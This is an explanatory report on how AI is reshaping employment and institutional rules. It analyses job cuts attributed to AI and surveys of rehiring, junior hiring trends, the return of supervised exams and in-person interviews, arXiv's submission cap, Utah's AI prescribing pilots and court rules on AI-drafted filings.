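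Job advertisements are also an indirect measure of both practices. A firm can advertise a job and never fill it, or ask for AI skills that the new employee never uses. A firm that gives chatbots to its existing staff may not mention AI in any advertisement. Most of Schubert's analysis counts only fully remote jobs, so a firm that moved from fully remote to hybrid work would appear to have abandoned home working. The data describe new positions, while most people who work from home are in existing jobs. This may help explain why home working has declined only slowly nationally since 2023, even though remote hiring at some firms fell sharply.

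## Job cuts attributed to AI, and rehiring

A firm that has dismissed people because of AI cannot undo the change as easily as one whose staff use AI only as an aid. Some firms reverse their cuts, but Bussewitz reports that it is hard to know how often. Published figures range from about 5% to 68%, largely because they measure different things.

### How many cuts employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce and the reasons they give. From January to November 2026, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), compared with 54,836 in all of 2025.

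AI's share of all announced job cuts rose from 4.5% to 21%, partly because the total shrank. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in those 11 months, 41% fewer than a year earlier, with the steepest fall in government (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12%.

The number of job cuts attributed to AI varies widely from month to month. AI accounted for 112,713 cuts by the end of July, or about 16,000 a month, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The average fell below 3,000 a month from August through October, and then the monthly total rose to 20,992 in November. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Challenger as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers are now citing AI too. Some companies announce cuts years in advance.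 Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030.

These cuts are a small share of American layoffs. Gallup cites official figures of 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026, while AI-attributed cuts averaged about 13,000 a month, or 0.7% of that. Challenger's count leaves out firms that cut jobs without announcing it or don't replace people who leave, so AI's true share could be higher.

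### Why "attributed" does not mean "caused"

Employers have reasons to blame job cuts on AI even when something else caused them. Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out that a chief executive can take more pride in citing AI than in admitting to over-hiring after the pandemic. Angelo (2026) reports in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, calls this "AI washing", though he thinks AI has displaced some workers as well. Angelo also reports that Microsoft and Meta cut staff to free up cash for AI spending, which is different from having AI do the work.

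Davenport and Srinivasan found that other firms cut jobs because of AI's potential. Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* describes clients whose chief executives want to replace a fifth of the staff with AI, and reports that nine times out of ten the client has no tested system ready to take over. Nita Chhinzer, a management professor quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026), thinks this may be one of the first times companies have cut jobs before the savings appeared.

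Whether a job comes back depends partly on the real reason it was cut. A firm that had over-hired has no need to refill the posts if AI performs poorly. A firm that cut staff to pay for data centres may hire again once that spending falls, however well its AI works. Only a firm that expected AI to do the work will learn that it still needs people if the AI fails.

A survey by Gartner, another research firm, suggests that many cuts had little to do with how well AI worked. Gartner questioned 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Angelo reports that 80% of the companies that had tried AI or other autonomous technology had cut staff, but cuts were about as common where the technology paid off as where it did not. Cuts are much rarer among ordinary businesses, since two-thirds of the AI-using firms in the Census survey said AI had replaced none of their people's work.

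### Surveys of regret and rehiring

Most of the evidence on reversals comes from companies that sell services to employers. The earliest of their surveys is Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025). Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports a survey by Careerminds, and *‘AI rebounding’* (Hong, 2026) reports one by Robert Half. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes a survey by SHL and a forecast by Gartner. Visier's *Layoff Boomerangs* uses employment records instead of opinions.

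| Firm | What it sells | Source of the figure | Percentage of what? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orgvue | Workforce planning software | About 1,000 senior leaders, published April 2025 | Leaders whose firms made redundancies because of AI | 55% admit wrong decisions |
| Careerminds | Workforce planning tools | 600 personnel managers who had made layoffs, February 2026 | Organisations that made AI-led layoffs | 68% refilled at least a quarter of the roles |
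| Robert Half | Recruitment | US hiring managers, July 2026 | Managers whose organisations cut positions because of AI | 32% reinstated the same or similar roles |
| SHL | Tests for assessing staff | 1,029 American and 1,007 British workers, June–July 2026 | All workers surveyed | 19% of Americans and 13% of Britons say AI replaced them and the employer then asked them back |
| Gartner | Research and advice | Forecast, September 2026 | People laid off because AI replaced them | 30% will need rehiring by 2029 |
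| Visier | Workforce analytics | Records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies | Everyone laid off, for any reason | 5.3% rehired by the same company |

#### Where the 55% comes from

In a survey Orgvue published in April 2025, 39% of leaders had made people redundant as a result of deploying AI, and 55% of that group, or about 21% of all the leaders, admitted making wrong decisions about those redundancies. A wrong decision might mean choosing the wrong people or cutting too many, so these leaders may still think some cuts were right. News reports often use the same percentage for a broader claim, that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. The Washington Times (2026) credited that figure to Forrester in March, and Stan did the same in August.

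Forrester probably took the number from Orgvue, since two separate surveys are unlikely to find the same percentage on such similar questions. But ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* treats the two as separate studies, so this isn't certain.

#### What SHL's 19% measures

SHL's 19% is a share of all the American workers it surveyed. Hong's article says so, but its headline refers to "Nearly 20% of U.S. workers replaced by AI", which would be a share of a much smaller group.

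Read correctly, the 19% figure is too high to believe. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so it would mean some 30 million had lost a job to AI and then heard from the same employer again. At March's rate, American employers lay off or discharge about 23 million people a year for all reasons. Challenger has counted only 214,218 job cuts attributed to AI since 2023.

Some respondents may have counted the loss of one task or a freelance contract. Others may have rushed through the online form, as about 16% did in Barrero and colleagues' survey. SHL's survey also counts invitations to return, so even accurate answers would not measure completed rehires.

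#### Roles refilled and people rehired

In the Careerminds survey, 32.7% of organisations had refilled 25–50% of the roles they cut, and 35.6% had refilled more than half. The Washington Times reported the second figure as the share of companies that had rehired more than half "of those fired", but Careerminds had asked about roles, whether the same people or new ones filled them. Because the survey grouped its answers into bands, the average organisation could have refilled anywhere from about 26% of the roles it cut, if every organisation was at the bottom of its band, to 60%, if every organisation was at the top.

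CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* may overstate the regret in Careerminds' survey. It bases its headline on the 8.4% of managers who would repeat the layoff process without any changes, but half of all the managers wanted only selective changes, such as cutting different roles.

Robert Half asked managers why they had reinstated roles. About 40% said the roles needed knowledge of the organisation that AI could not replace, and 38% said the roles needed more human oversight than expected. But 39% cited increased business demand, which can lead a firm to restore jobs even when AI has done everything the firm hoped for.

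Gartner's figures are forecasts, and it is too early to check them. Besides the 30%, Gartner predicted in February 2026 that half of the businesses that had cut customer service jobs would refill them under new titles by 2027, according to TechSpot. The Washington Times applied that forecast to all companies that had cut jobs because of AI. In an earlier Gartner survey of 321 customer service leaders, only 20% had reduced headcount as they turned to AI, so the forecast implies rehiring in perhaps a tenth of customer service departments.

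Visier has the best data, but little of it concerns AI. Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back* explains that the 5.3% covers people rehired within 15 months, in records from 2018 to 2024. Most of those layoffs happened before employers began blaming AI. The rate was steady for years and recently began to rise, according to TechSpot's *New data shows companies are rehiring former employees as AI falls short*. The headline of Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) therefore goes beyond the evidence. The figure is more useful as a baseline. A firm that cuts 100 people because of AI and takes five of them back is rehiring at about the rate large employers already did.

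Percentages for the same job cuts can differ greatly, depending on whether they count firms with regrets, roles refilled or workers rehired. Suppose 100 firms each cut 20 jobs because of AI, or 2,000 in total. Managers at 55 of the firms later say they made mistakes. Thirty-two firms refill six jobs each, or 192 in total, and former employees take 100 of those. A journalist could accurately report that 55% of firms had regrets, that 32% had rehired or that 5% of the workers got their jobs back. About 90% of the job cuts would still have lasted.

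Only the Careerminds survey measures the share of roles refilled, and it relies on three days of polling by a company that sells tools for avoiding bad layoffs. The true share could easily be below 26%. Some refilled roles may also be cut again as models improve.

### Klarna, Ford and Commonwealth Bank

In the three best-known reversals, the companies changed their plans for staff but went on using AI.

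Klarna announced in February 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. Many of the agents it displaced worked for outside contractors, and Klarna's own workforce shrank mainly because the company stopped replacing people who left. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the chief executive, told Bloomberg that service quality had suffered because the company had focused too much on cost. When Klarna started recruiting people again, it directly hired only a "small number", for complex and sensitive cases, a spokesperson told Hong. Klarna's use of AI grew during this supposed retreat, and by November 2025 the company put the chatbot's work at the equivalent of 853 agents.

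Ford is a weaker example of rehiring after AI layoffs. Hong writes that the company hired and promoted 350 experienced engineers in June 2026, but Ford only disclosed the figure that month. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that Ford hired, promoted or brought back about 350 engineers over the previous three years. Many were former employees, but none of these reports says that Ford had dismissed them because of AI.

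Ford's automated quality checks had missed faults. Charles Poon, a vice president, said the company had wrongly thought that introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements would be enough. The engineers now look for likely failures before a part reaches the factory, and Ford's chief executive credits this with saving hundreds of millions of dollars in warranty and recall costs. A spokesperson told Bussewitz that AI was still an important part of the gains in quality, alongside the engineers' expertise. Ford's spending on the engineers looks more like a late investment to complement its AI than a return to working without it.

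Commonwealth Bank linked its 45 planned cuts directly to AI, saying in 2025 that its voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The employees' union replied that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime to cope. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) reports that the bank then called the cuts an "error". The plan failed at least partly because the bank underestimated how much work remained. In the month it admitted the error, the bank also announced a partnership with OpenAI. The union could challenge the figures before the staff had left, which probably made this reversal faster and more complete than most.

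Lists of reversals also contain doubtful cases. Information Age says IBM cut 8,000 workers in 2023 to bring in automation and later rehired some. The number probably comes from an interview that year in which IBM's chief executive predicted that AI could replace about 7,800 jobs over five years.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

Firms can also reduce staff by hiring fewer beginners, which doesn't appear in Challenger's count because it needs no announcement. The best-known evidence is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), for which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. After ChatGPT's release, employment of young workers fell in the occupations where AI could do the most work, relative to those where it could do the least. Employment of older workers showed little such difference.

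The paper's first version estimated a 13% relative fall in employment for people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. It compared jobs within the same firms, so a bad year for technology companies could not produce the result alone. If employment fell by 4% in exposed occupations and grew by 10% elsewhere, the relative fall would also be about 13%, so the figure does not necessarily mean that 13% of the jobs disappeared.

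Other researchers disagree about whether AI is responsible. Brookings reviews several of their studies and judges the evidence inconclusive. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) found that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations, although their survey provided too little data to study narrow age groups closely. Iscenko and Millet (2026), who both work for Google, found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and blamed rising interest rates. Frank and colleagues (2026) found much the same timing.

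In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and hours for about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. They found that chatbots had almost no average effect on pay or hours through 2024. This is strong evidence about people who already had jobs and used the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but weaker evidence about graduates who weren't hired or about the much more capable AI of 2026.

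#### Remote work as a rival explanation

Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* describes research by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who argue that working from home explains the decline in the junior share of new hires better than AI does. In four countries, that share was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. A separate estimate for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York is that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since before the pandemic.

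The proposed explanation is that beginners learn less when nobody sits near them. Software engineers at one large company received more feedback, mostly from senior staff, when they sat near colleagues. The senior engineers wrote more code when they worked from home because they spent less time mentoring. Remote work also lets a firm recruit experienced people from far away instead of training beginners.

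Remote work and AI are hard to separate as explanations because, across occupations, suitability for home working and exposure to AI correlate at 0.77. When Lambert and Schindler used both measures to predict junior hiring, remote work was the better predictor. But such a comparison favours whichever cause is measured more accurately. Their measure of remote work comes from what job advertisements offer, while their measure of AI exposure is a judgement of what AI could do. The timing does not fit remote work perfectly either. Offices emptied in spring 2020, but the decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, around the time that interest rates started to rise.

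AI is an unlikely cause of the early decline, since only 5.4% of American firms used it by early 2024. It may matter more now. Forked Lightning suggests that studies would do better to start from the launch of Claude Code in May 2025 than from ChatGPT's. It also cites a paper by Lichtinger and Maasoum that identifies when each firm adopted AI and finds that junior employment fell soon afterwards, mostly through slower hiring rather than dismissals. However, firms choose when to adopt AI, and some may do so as part of a wider effort to cut costs.

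The cause of the decline in junior hiring affects what would reverse it. If high interest rates caused it, hiring should recover when borrowing becomes cheaper. If remote work caused it, a firm could give up AI entirely and still hire few beginners. There are faint signs of recovery. Blumenfeld reports that in November, employers' hiring plans for 2026 were 36% above the previous year's. In March, the head of a job search company told The Washington Times that firms were reposting junior jobs like those they had cut 6 to 12 months earlier. Neither report is specific to the occupations most exposed to AI.

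### Why missed hiring may be harder to reverse

A firm that hired no graduates in 2025 can't undo that decision by calling back former staff, as it might after a layoff, and none of the rehiring surveys would count the decision as a mistake. The firm will also notice the problem later. More than half of the managers in Careerminds' survey said that they had refilled jobs within six months, but a firm that skipped the 2025 graduates won't find itself short of people with five years' experience until about 2030.

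Forked Lightning compares hiring a beginner to buying equipment, because the firm pays first and benefits later. Suppose a beginner costs $90,000 a year in pay and supervision and does routine work worth $70,000. After three years, the firm has spent a net $60,000 on training. If the trained employee then produces $40,000 a year more than they cost, the firm recovers its money in a year and a half. Now suppose AI can do most of the routine work cheaply, so the beginner's share is worth only $30,000 a year. Three years of training then costs $180,000, and the employee must stay another four and a half years for the firm to break even. Many will leave before then, often for a rival that paid nothing to train them.

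When employers restore jobs because AI has disappointed them, those jobs are likely to go to experienced people. The managers in Robert Half's survey wanted knowledge of the organisation, relationships with clients and the ability to check AI's work, all of which beginners lack. Junior hiring might recover only once experienced staff become so scarce and expensive that training beginners is worth the money again. But a firm that resumes junior hiring in 2028 will lack the people with three years' experience it would otherwise have had by then, and it may have fewer senior staff to teach the beginners.

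The graduates who missed out can also earn less for years. Research on Canadian men who left university during recessions found that they initially earned about 9% less than those who graduated in better times, and took around ten years to catch up. AI could shorten that delay if it helps beginners learn faster, as it seems to have done for some customer service agents. AI could also make the experience they missed unnecessary. Forked Lightning argues that AI is unlikely to stay good enough to replace juniors but too weak to replace their managers. If it replaces both, firms may never need the people they failed to train, and only those people would lose out.

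## How schools, employers, publishers and regulators are changing their rules because of AI

AI-driven changes include more than new practices such as replacing staff with AI. Some schools, employers and publishers have responded to AI by returning to an older practice or by limiting what people may send them.

Many of these institutions had relied on writing taking effort. An essay, job application, scientific paper or legal brief took hours to produce, so readers could learn something about the author from a good one, and few people could send in dozens. AI has made such documents quick and easy to produce. The problem in medical prescribing is different. Existing rules require a licensed professional to prescribe, even where a state wants to find out whether AI could do the work.

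### Homework and exams

ALEKS, an online maths platform owned by the publisher McGraw Hill, records how long students spend on each problem. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used 3.2 million of these records from 2015 to 2025 to compare word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems are much harder to give to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

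After ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter relative to graph problems, or 26.9% over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, while the youngest pupils, in Grade 5, showed no detectable change. Time on graph problems stayed stable, so a general change in the students or the platform probably didn't cause the fall.

To check whether students had become faster because chatbots had taught them well, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at a separate test that more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in maths courses. Some students take it at a supervised test centre and others at home. Time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems when students were unsupervised, but did not fall when they were supervised.

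Relative to graph problems, students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% on supervised tests and rose by 85% on unsupervised ones. If students had previously answered 60% of word problems correctly, they would now answer about 53% correctly with supervision and 74% without it. A college that looked only at unsupervised scores would have thought its students were improving.

The supervised result is imprecise, since it rests on 6,698 answers and the odds could have fallen by anywhere from 2% to 44%. The homework and the placement tests also came from different groups of students, and nobody observed whether they used AI. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill. But the pattern matches the Turkish trial, in which students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse on an unaided exam.

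Unsupervised work can still help students learn, but it no longer reliably shows what they can do alone. The University of Sydney has reached the same conclusion, and since 2025 it has divided assessments into supervised ones, where teachers control the use of AI, and open ones, where students may generally use it.

#### How far exams have returned

There seems to be no national count of handwritten or oral exams, so the evidence is indirect. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that campus shops' sales of blue books, the booklets in which American students handwrite exams, had risen by more than 30% in a year at Texas A&M University and by 80% over two years at the University of California, Berkeley. Part of the rise may be a recovery, because the pandemic had cut demand for the booklets.

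Syllabuses are better evidence. For *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read 36,357 syllabuses from one American university. They calculated the share of each course's final grade that came from work students could do with AI out of the instructor's view, such as essays and take-home exams. That share peaked during the pandemic and has since fallen, but the median is still higher than before the pandemic.

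The fall began before ChatGPT appeared, so some of the return to supervised exams is the end of a pandemic practice. AI may have made the return faster or larger, but a comparison with 2021 alone would overstate its effect. In other cases, institutions explicitly cite AI. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, a professional body based in Britain, let candidates take exams at home during the pandemic. In December 2025 it announced that it would end most remote exams from March 2026 because cheating methods, including the use of AI, were developing faster than its safeguards.

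Zumel Dumlao and colleagues used the same syllabuses to test whether AI had distorted grades. If students were having AI do their work, grades should have risen most in courses that relied on unsupervised assignments. They found an effect either indistinguishable from zero or small, depending on whether they assumed that the pandemic's influence on grades had faded or lasted. They ruled out an average rise of more than 0.11 points on a four-point scale. School test scores also predicted university grades about as well as before.

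This weakens the claim that university grades have already lost their meaning, and so weakens the case for moving all assessment into exam halls. It is still consistent with the maths results, because instructors can mark more strictly or change their assignments, and a grade is only a rough measure of learning.

#### What would undo the change

Supervised exams need rooms, invigilators and marking time, so a university that dropped them would save money. Dropping them would harm employers and later instructors who rely on its grades, as well as students who did their own work, but none of these people decide how a course is assessed. Rismanchian and colleagues warn that supervision is hardest to afford for poorly funded institutions, which may therefore be the first to abandon it.

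A university can bring back exams on its own, but if its grades then fall and its rivals' grades do not, its graduates may look worse to employers and students may avoid its courses. A shared rule, such as a professional body's exam policy, avoids that problem.

Better detection could remove the need for supervision, but it would have to be very accurate. In OpenAI's tests, the detector it withdrew in July 2023 caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If AI had written 20 of a class's 100 essays, the detector would have caught about five of them and wrongly flagged about seven of the others. Later detectors are better, but even a 1% false-positive rate would mean 100 honest essays wrongly flagged out of every 10,000.

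Supervision becomes more necessary as AI improves. Setting more graph problems would help only until students have AI that can operate a web browser, whereas a supervised exam works however capable AI becomes. AI can also make an old method, the oral exam, cheaper. Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University, used an AI voice agent to examine 36 students for about $15 in total. Somebody still has to make sure that the student isn't getting answers from another AI.

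### Job applications and interviews

A tailored job application used to help employers identify good candidates because good candidates found it easier to write. Suppose writing one takes a well-qualified person an hour and a poorly qualified person three hours, their time is worth $20 an hour, and a tailored application is worth $40 in better job prospects. The well-qualified person gains $20 by writing one, while the other would lose $20 and so doesn't. If a chatbot cuts the time to five minutes for both, both send one, and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

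Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studied written applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Before language models, employers were willing to pay noticeably more for freelancers whose applications closely matched the job, but afterwards they were not. In a model fitted to the data, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often when written applications were useless as a signal.

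Those two percentages come from a simulation and may be too large for ordinary jobs, where employers also have references, qualifications and interviews. The drop in what employers would pay is stronger evidence because it comes from their actual choices.

Some employers have gone back to interviewing candidates in person. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in June 2025 that the company would bring back at least one in-person interview. In a Gartner survey that year, 72% of recruitment leaders said they were holding in-person interviews to combat fraud, although this could include firms that did so for only a few jobs. Remote interviews had become common during the pandemic, so here too AI is helping to reverse an earlier change.

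Meeting candidates in person prevents them from reading out chatbot answers or sending someone else, but it doesn't make interviewers better judges. Sackett and colleagues (2022), reviewing decades of research, estimated a correlation of 0.42 between interview ratings and later job performance when every candidate answers the same planned questions, but only 0.19 for unplanned conversations. An employer that replaces a useless cover letter with an informal chat may therefore gain little.

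Other employers have AI conduct the interview. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) studied a recruitment firm that randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to a human or an AI interviewer. Human recruiters decided whom to hire in both cases. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more job offers and were 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI.

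The trial is large and randomized, so it is good evidence about jobs that mostly involve talking to strangers. It is weaker evidence about jobs where candidates have more to gain from secretly using AI to answer questions.

In-person interviews will probably be less durable than the written application's loss of value. They use up employers' time and travel budgets, require no lasting investment and have no network effect to sustain them. A firm that found a reliable way to check remote candidates would save money, and applicants who live far away would benefit. But no single employer can restore the value of cover letters.

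### Scientific papers

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, often before any journal has reviewed them. Volunteers check that each submission meets basic standards. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) called the limits a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect from authors who use AI.

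Monthly submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. They grew by about 10% a year for the first eight years and about 40% a year for the next two. In September 2026 there were also almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. According to Gault (2026), a small proportion of authors were submitting many poor papers, which delayed good ones by days or weeks.

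The limit followed three other restrictions within about a year, none of which kept the total down for long. Gault reports that arXiv stopped accepting most review articles and opinion papers in computer science, then required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and in May 2026 announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work.

The preprint server's author cap has not visibly slowed submissions so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, up 4.4% in a month. Growth of 40% a year is just under 3% a month, so the October figure shows no sign of a slowdown. However, one month is very little evidence, and submissions might have risen even more without the cap.

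The rule limits how many papers each person can submit but doesn't limit how many people can submit. Suppose 30,000 people submit one paper each and 1,000 people submit five each, for a total of 35,000. A limit of two per person cuts the total to 32,000. If AI then enables another 3,000 people to write one paper each, the total returns to 35,000. The limit also applies only to the person who submits a paper, and telescoper (2026), a physics and astronomy blog, predicts that large teams will avoid it by taking turns submitting.

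The total number of submissions is a poor measure of whether the limit worked. If the limit stopped the few people who were flooding the archive, moderators could waste less time even as submissions grew. Figures on delays and rejections would show whether that has happened.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the archive is letting its volunteers' available time set the pace of science. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory might now get results in days that used to take months. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. This objection grows stronger as AI improves. The limit does little harm to science if most of the extra papers are worthless, but if AI enables one person to write five good papers a month, the limit delays three of them.

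arXiv could cancel the limit without new equipment or staff, but moderators would have more work and some authors' papers would have to wait. The limit has no expiry date, so it continues until arXiv decides otherwise. Other archives don't have to adopt it, but they may receive the papers arXiv turns away, which could push them towards similar rules. The limit would no longer be needed if software could reliably recognise worthless papers, whether people or AI wrote them.

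### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has loosened a rule to test what AI can do. In 2024 its legislature created an office that can suspend a state rule for one company's AI product if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the suspension lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by 12 months each time. The old rule then applies again unless the legislature or the agency rewrites it.

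Nolla Health began a one-year pilot on 5 October 2026 in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Adults pay $4.99 for a subscription, answer questions about their health and upload photos of their face, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The AI can choose only from approved creams and other skin treatments, and must refer severe cases to a person.

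In Utah's pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions, doctors check the AI less as the pilot goes on. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor reviews a sample each week. The state describes somewhat different stages, in which two doctors must approve each prescription at first, and reviews later become weekly and then monthly. It also requires the AI to agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time before the checks loosen.

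Nolla says that before the pilot, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations. Agreement measures whether the AI prescribes as a doctor would, not whether patients get better. The samples are also small. If doctors agreed in 96 of 100 cases, the true rate could be between about 90% and 99%. Even if none of the first 600 patients suffered serious harm, the true risk could be as high as one in 200. That uncertainty may be tolerable for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but such results would be weak support for extending the scheme to riskier drugs.

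#### Doctors' opposition to an earlier pilot

An earlier pilot in Utah lets Doctronic's AI renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The benefits are greatest for people who can't easily find or afford a doctor, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). TechTarget reports that, in early results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor, and that the doctors who checked its recommendations mostly agreed. Those doctors worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review.

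In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend this pilot. The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal and the board's role is only advisory, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board in June to support strong safeguards.

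The state has since tightened the terms. Doctronic originally needed 250 reviewed prescriptions in total before the AI could renew any by itself, but it now needs 250 for each group of drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has also removed two drugs from the list.

What happens when the pilots expire depends partly on doctors. Medicare's telehealth rules survived repeated expiry dates with help from doctors' organisations, whose members earned money from video visits. An AI that prescribes could take work from those same doctors. The companies have an interest in lobbying for a permanent rule, which would cost the state little, but they face organised opposition that telehealth mostly did not.

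Ending the pilots now would be easy. Companies would lose what they had spent, but they have no legal right to continue. Patients would go back to making appointments, which is a small loss for most people but a larger one where doctors are scarce. Ending the pilots would become harder if many patients came to rely on AI for prescriptions, or if clinics employed fewer staff because of it.

A federal decision against such systems could also end Utah's pilots, even if every patient had done well, because a state can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the acne system is a medical device that needs federal approval. The state says its pilots don't interfere with federal powers.

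### Court filings

Courts began making rules about AI after lawyers cited cases that did not exist. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited six decisions invented by ChatGPT. Weeks earlier Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, had ordered lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked what it wrote. Other judges issued similar orders.

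Courts still have different rules on AI. A federal appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed requiring a certificate on AI use in all its cases, then dropped the idea in June 2024 after lawyers objected. The Illinois Supreme Court allowed lawyers to use AI from January 2025 and said that judges should not require them to disclose it. Opponents of certificates point out that lawyers already had a duty to check their sources.

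It is unclear whether certificates work. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had listed several hundred cases worldwide involving invented material by late 2025, and the number was growing quickly. But more lawyers were using AI and more people were looking for its mistakes, so the growth doesn't show that the rules failed. Comparing error rates in courts that require certificates with those in similar courts that don't would be more useful.

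A judge can withdraw such an order in a day, which would save lawyers a little paperwork. Opponents and judges would be worse off if more false citations got through. An invented case is easier to detect than an AI-written essay because software can look it up in a database. Courts that ran this check on every filing would have little need for a certificate to guard against invented cases. They would still need to hold lawyers responsible for describing real cases wrongly, which is harder to catch automatically.

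### Which rules would be easiest to undo

| Change | Expiry date | Who benefits | Investment at stake | Must others move too? | What would remove the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised exams | None | Honest students, users of grades | Some: rooms, staff, new exams | Not strictly, but grades may suffer in comparison | Near-perfect detection |
| Interviews in person | None | Employers, well-qualified candidates | Little | No | Secure remote interviews |
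| Limit on papers | None, though called a stopgap | Moderators, authors of good papers | Almost none | No, but papers may go elsewhere | Reliable automatic screening |
| AI prescribing in Utah | 12 months, up to 36 with extensions | Patients without easy access to doctors, AI companies | Mostly the companies' | Federal regulators could block it | Proof of safety, which would justify a permanent rule |
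| Certificates for court filings | Usually none | Judges, opposing parties | Almost none | No | Automatic checks of citations |

The limit on papers and the court certificates look the most temporary, because they are easy to remove and better software could do the same job. Supervised exams look the most durable, because schools already know how to run them and each improvement in AI makes unsupervised work weaker evidence of what students can do. Their main weakness is cost, so a school short of money might drop them even when the need for them has grown.
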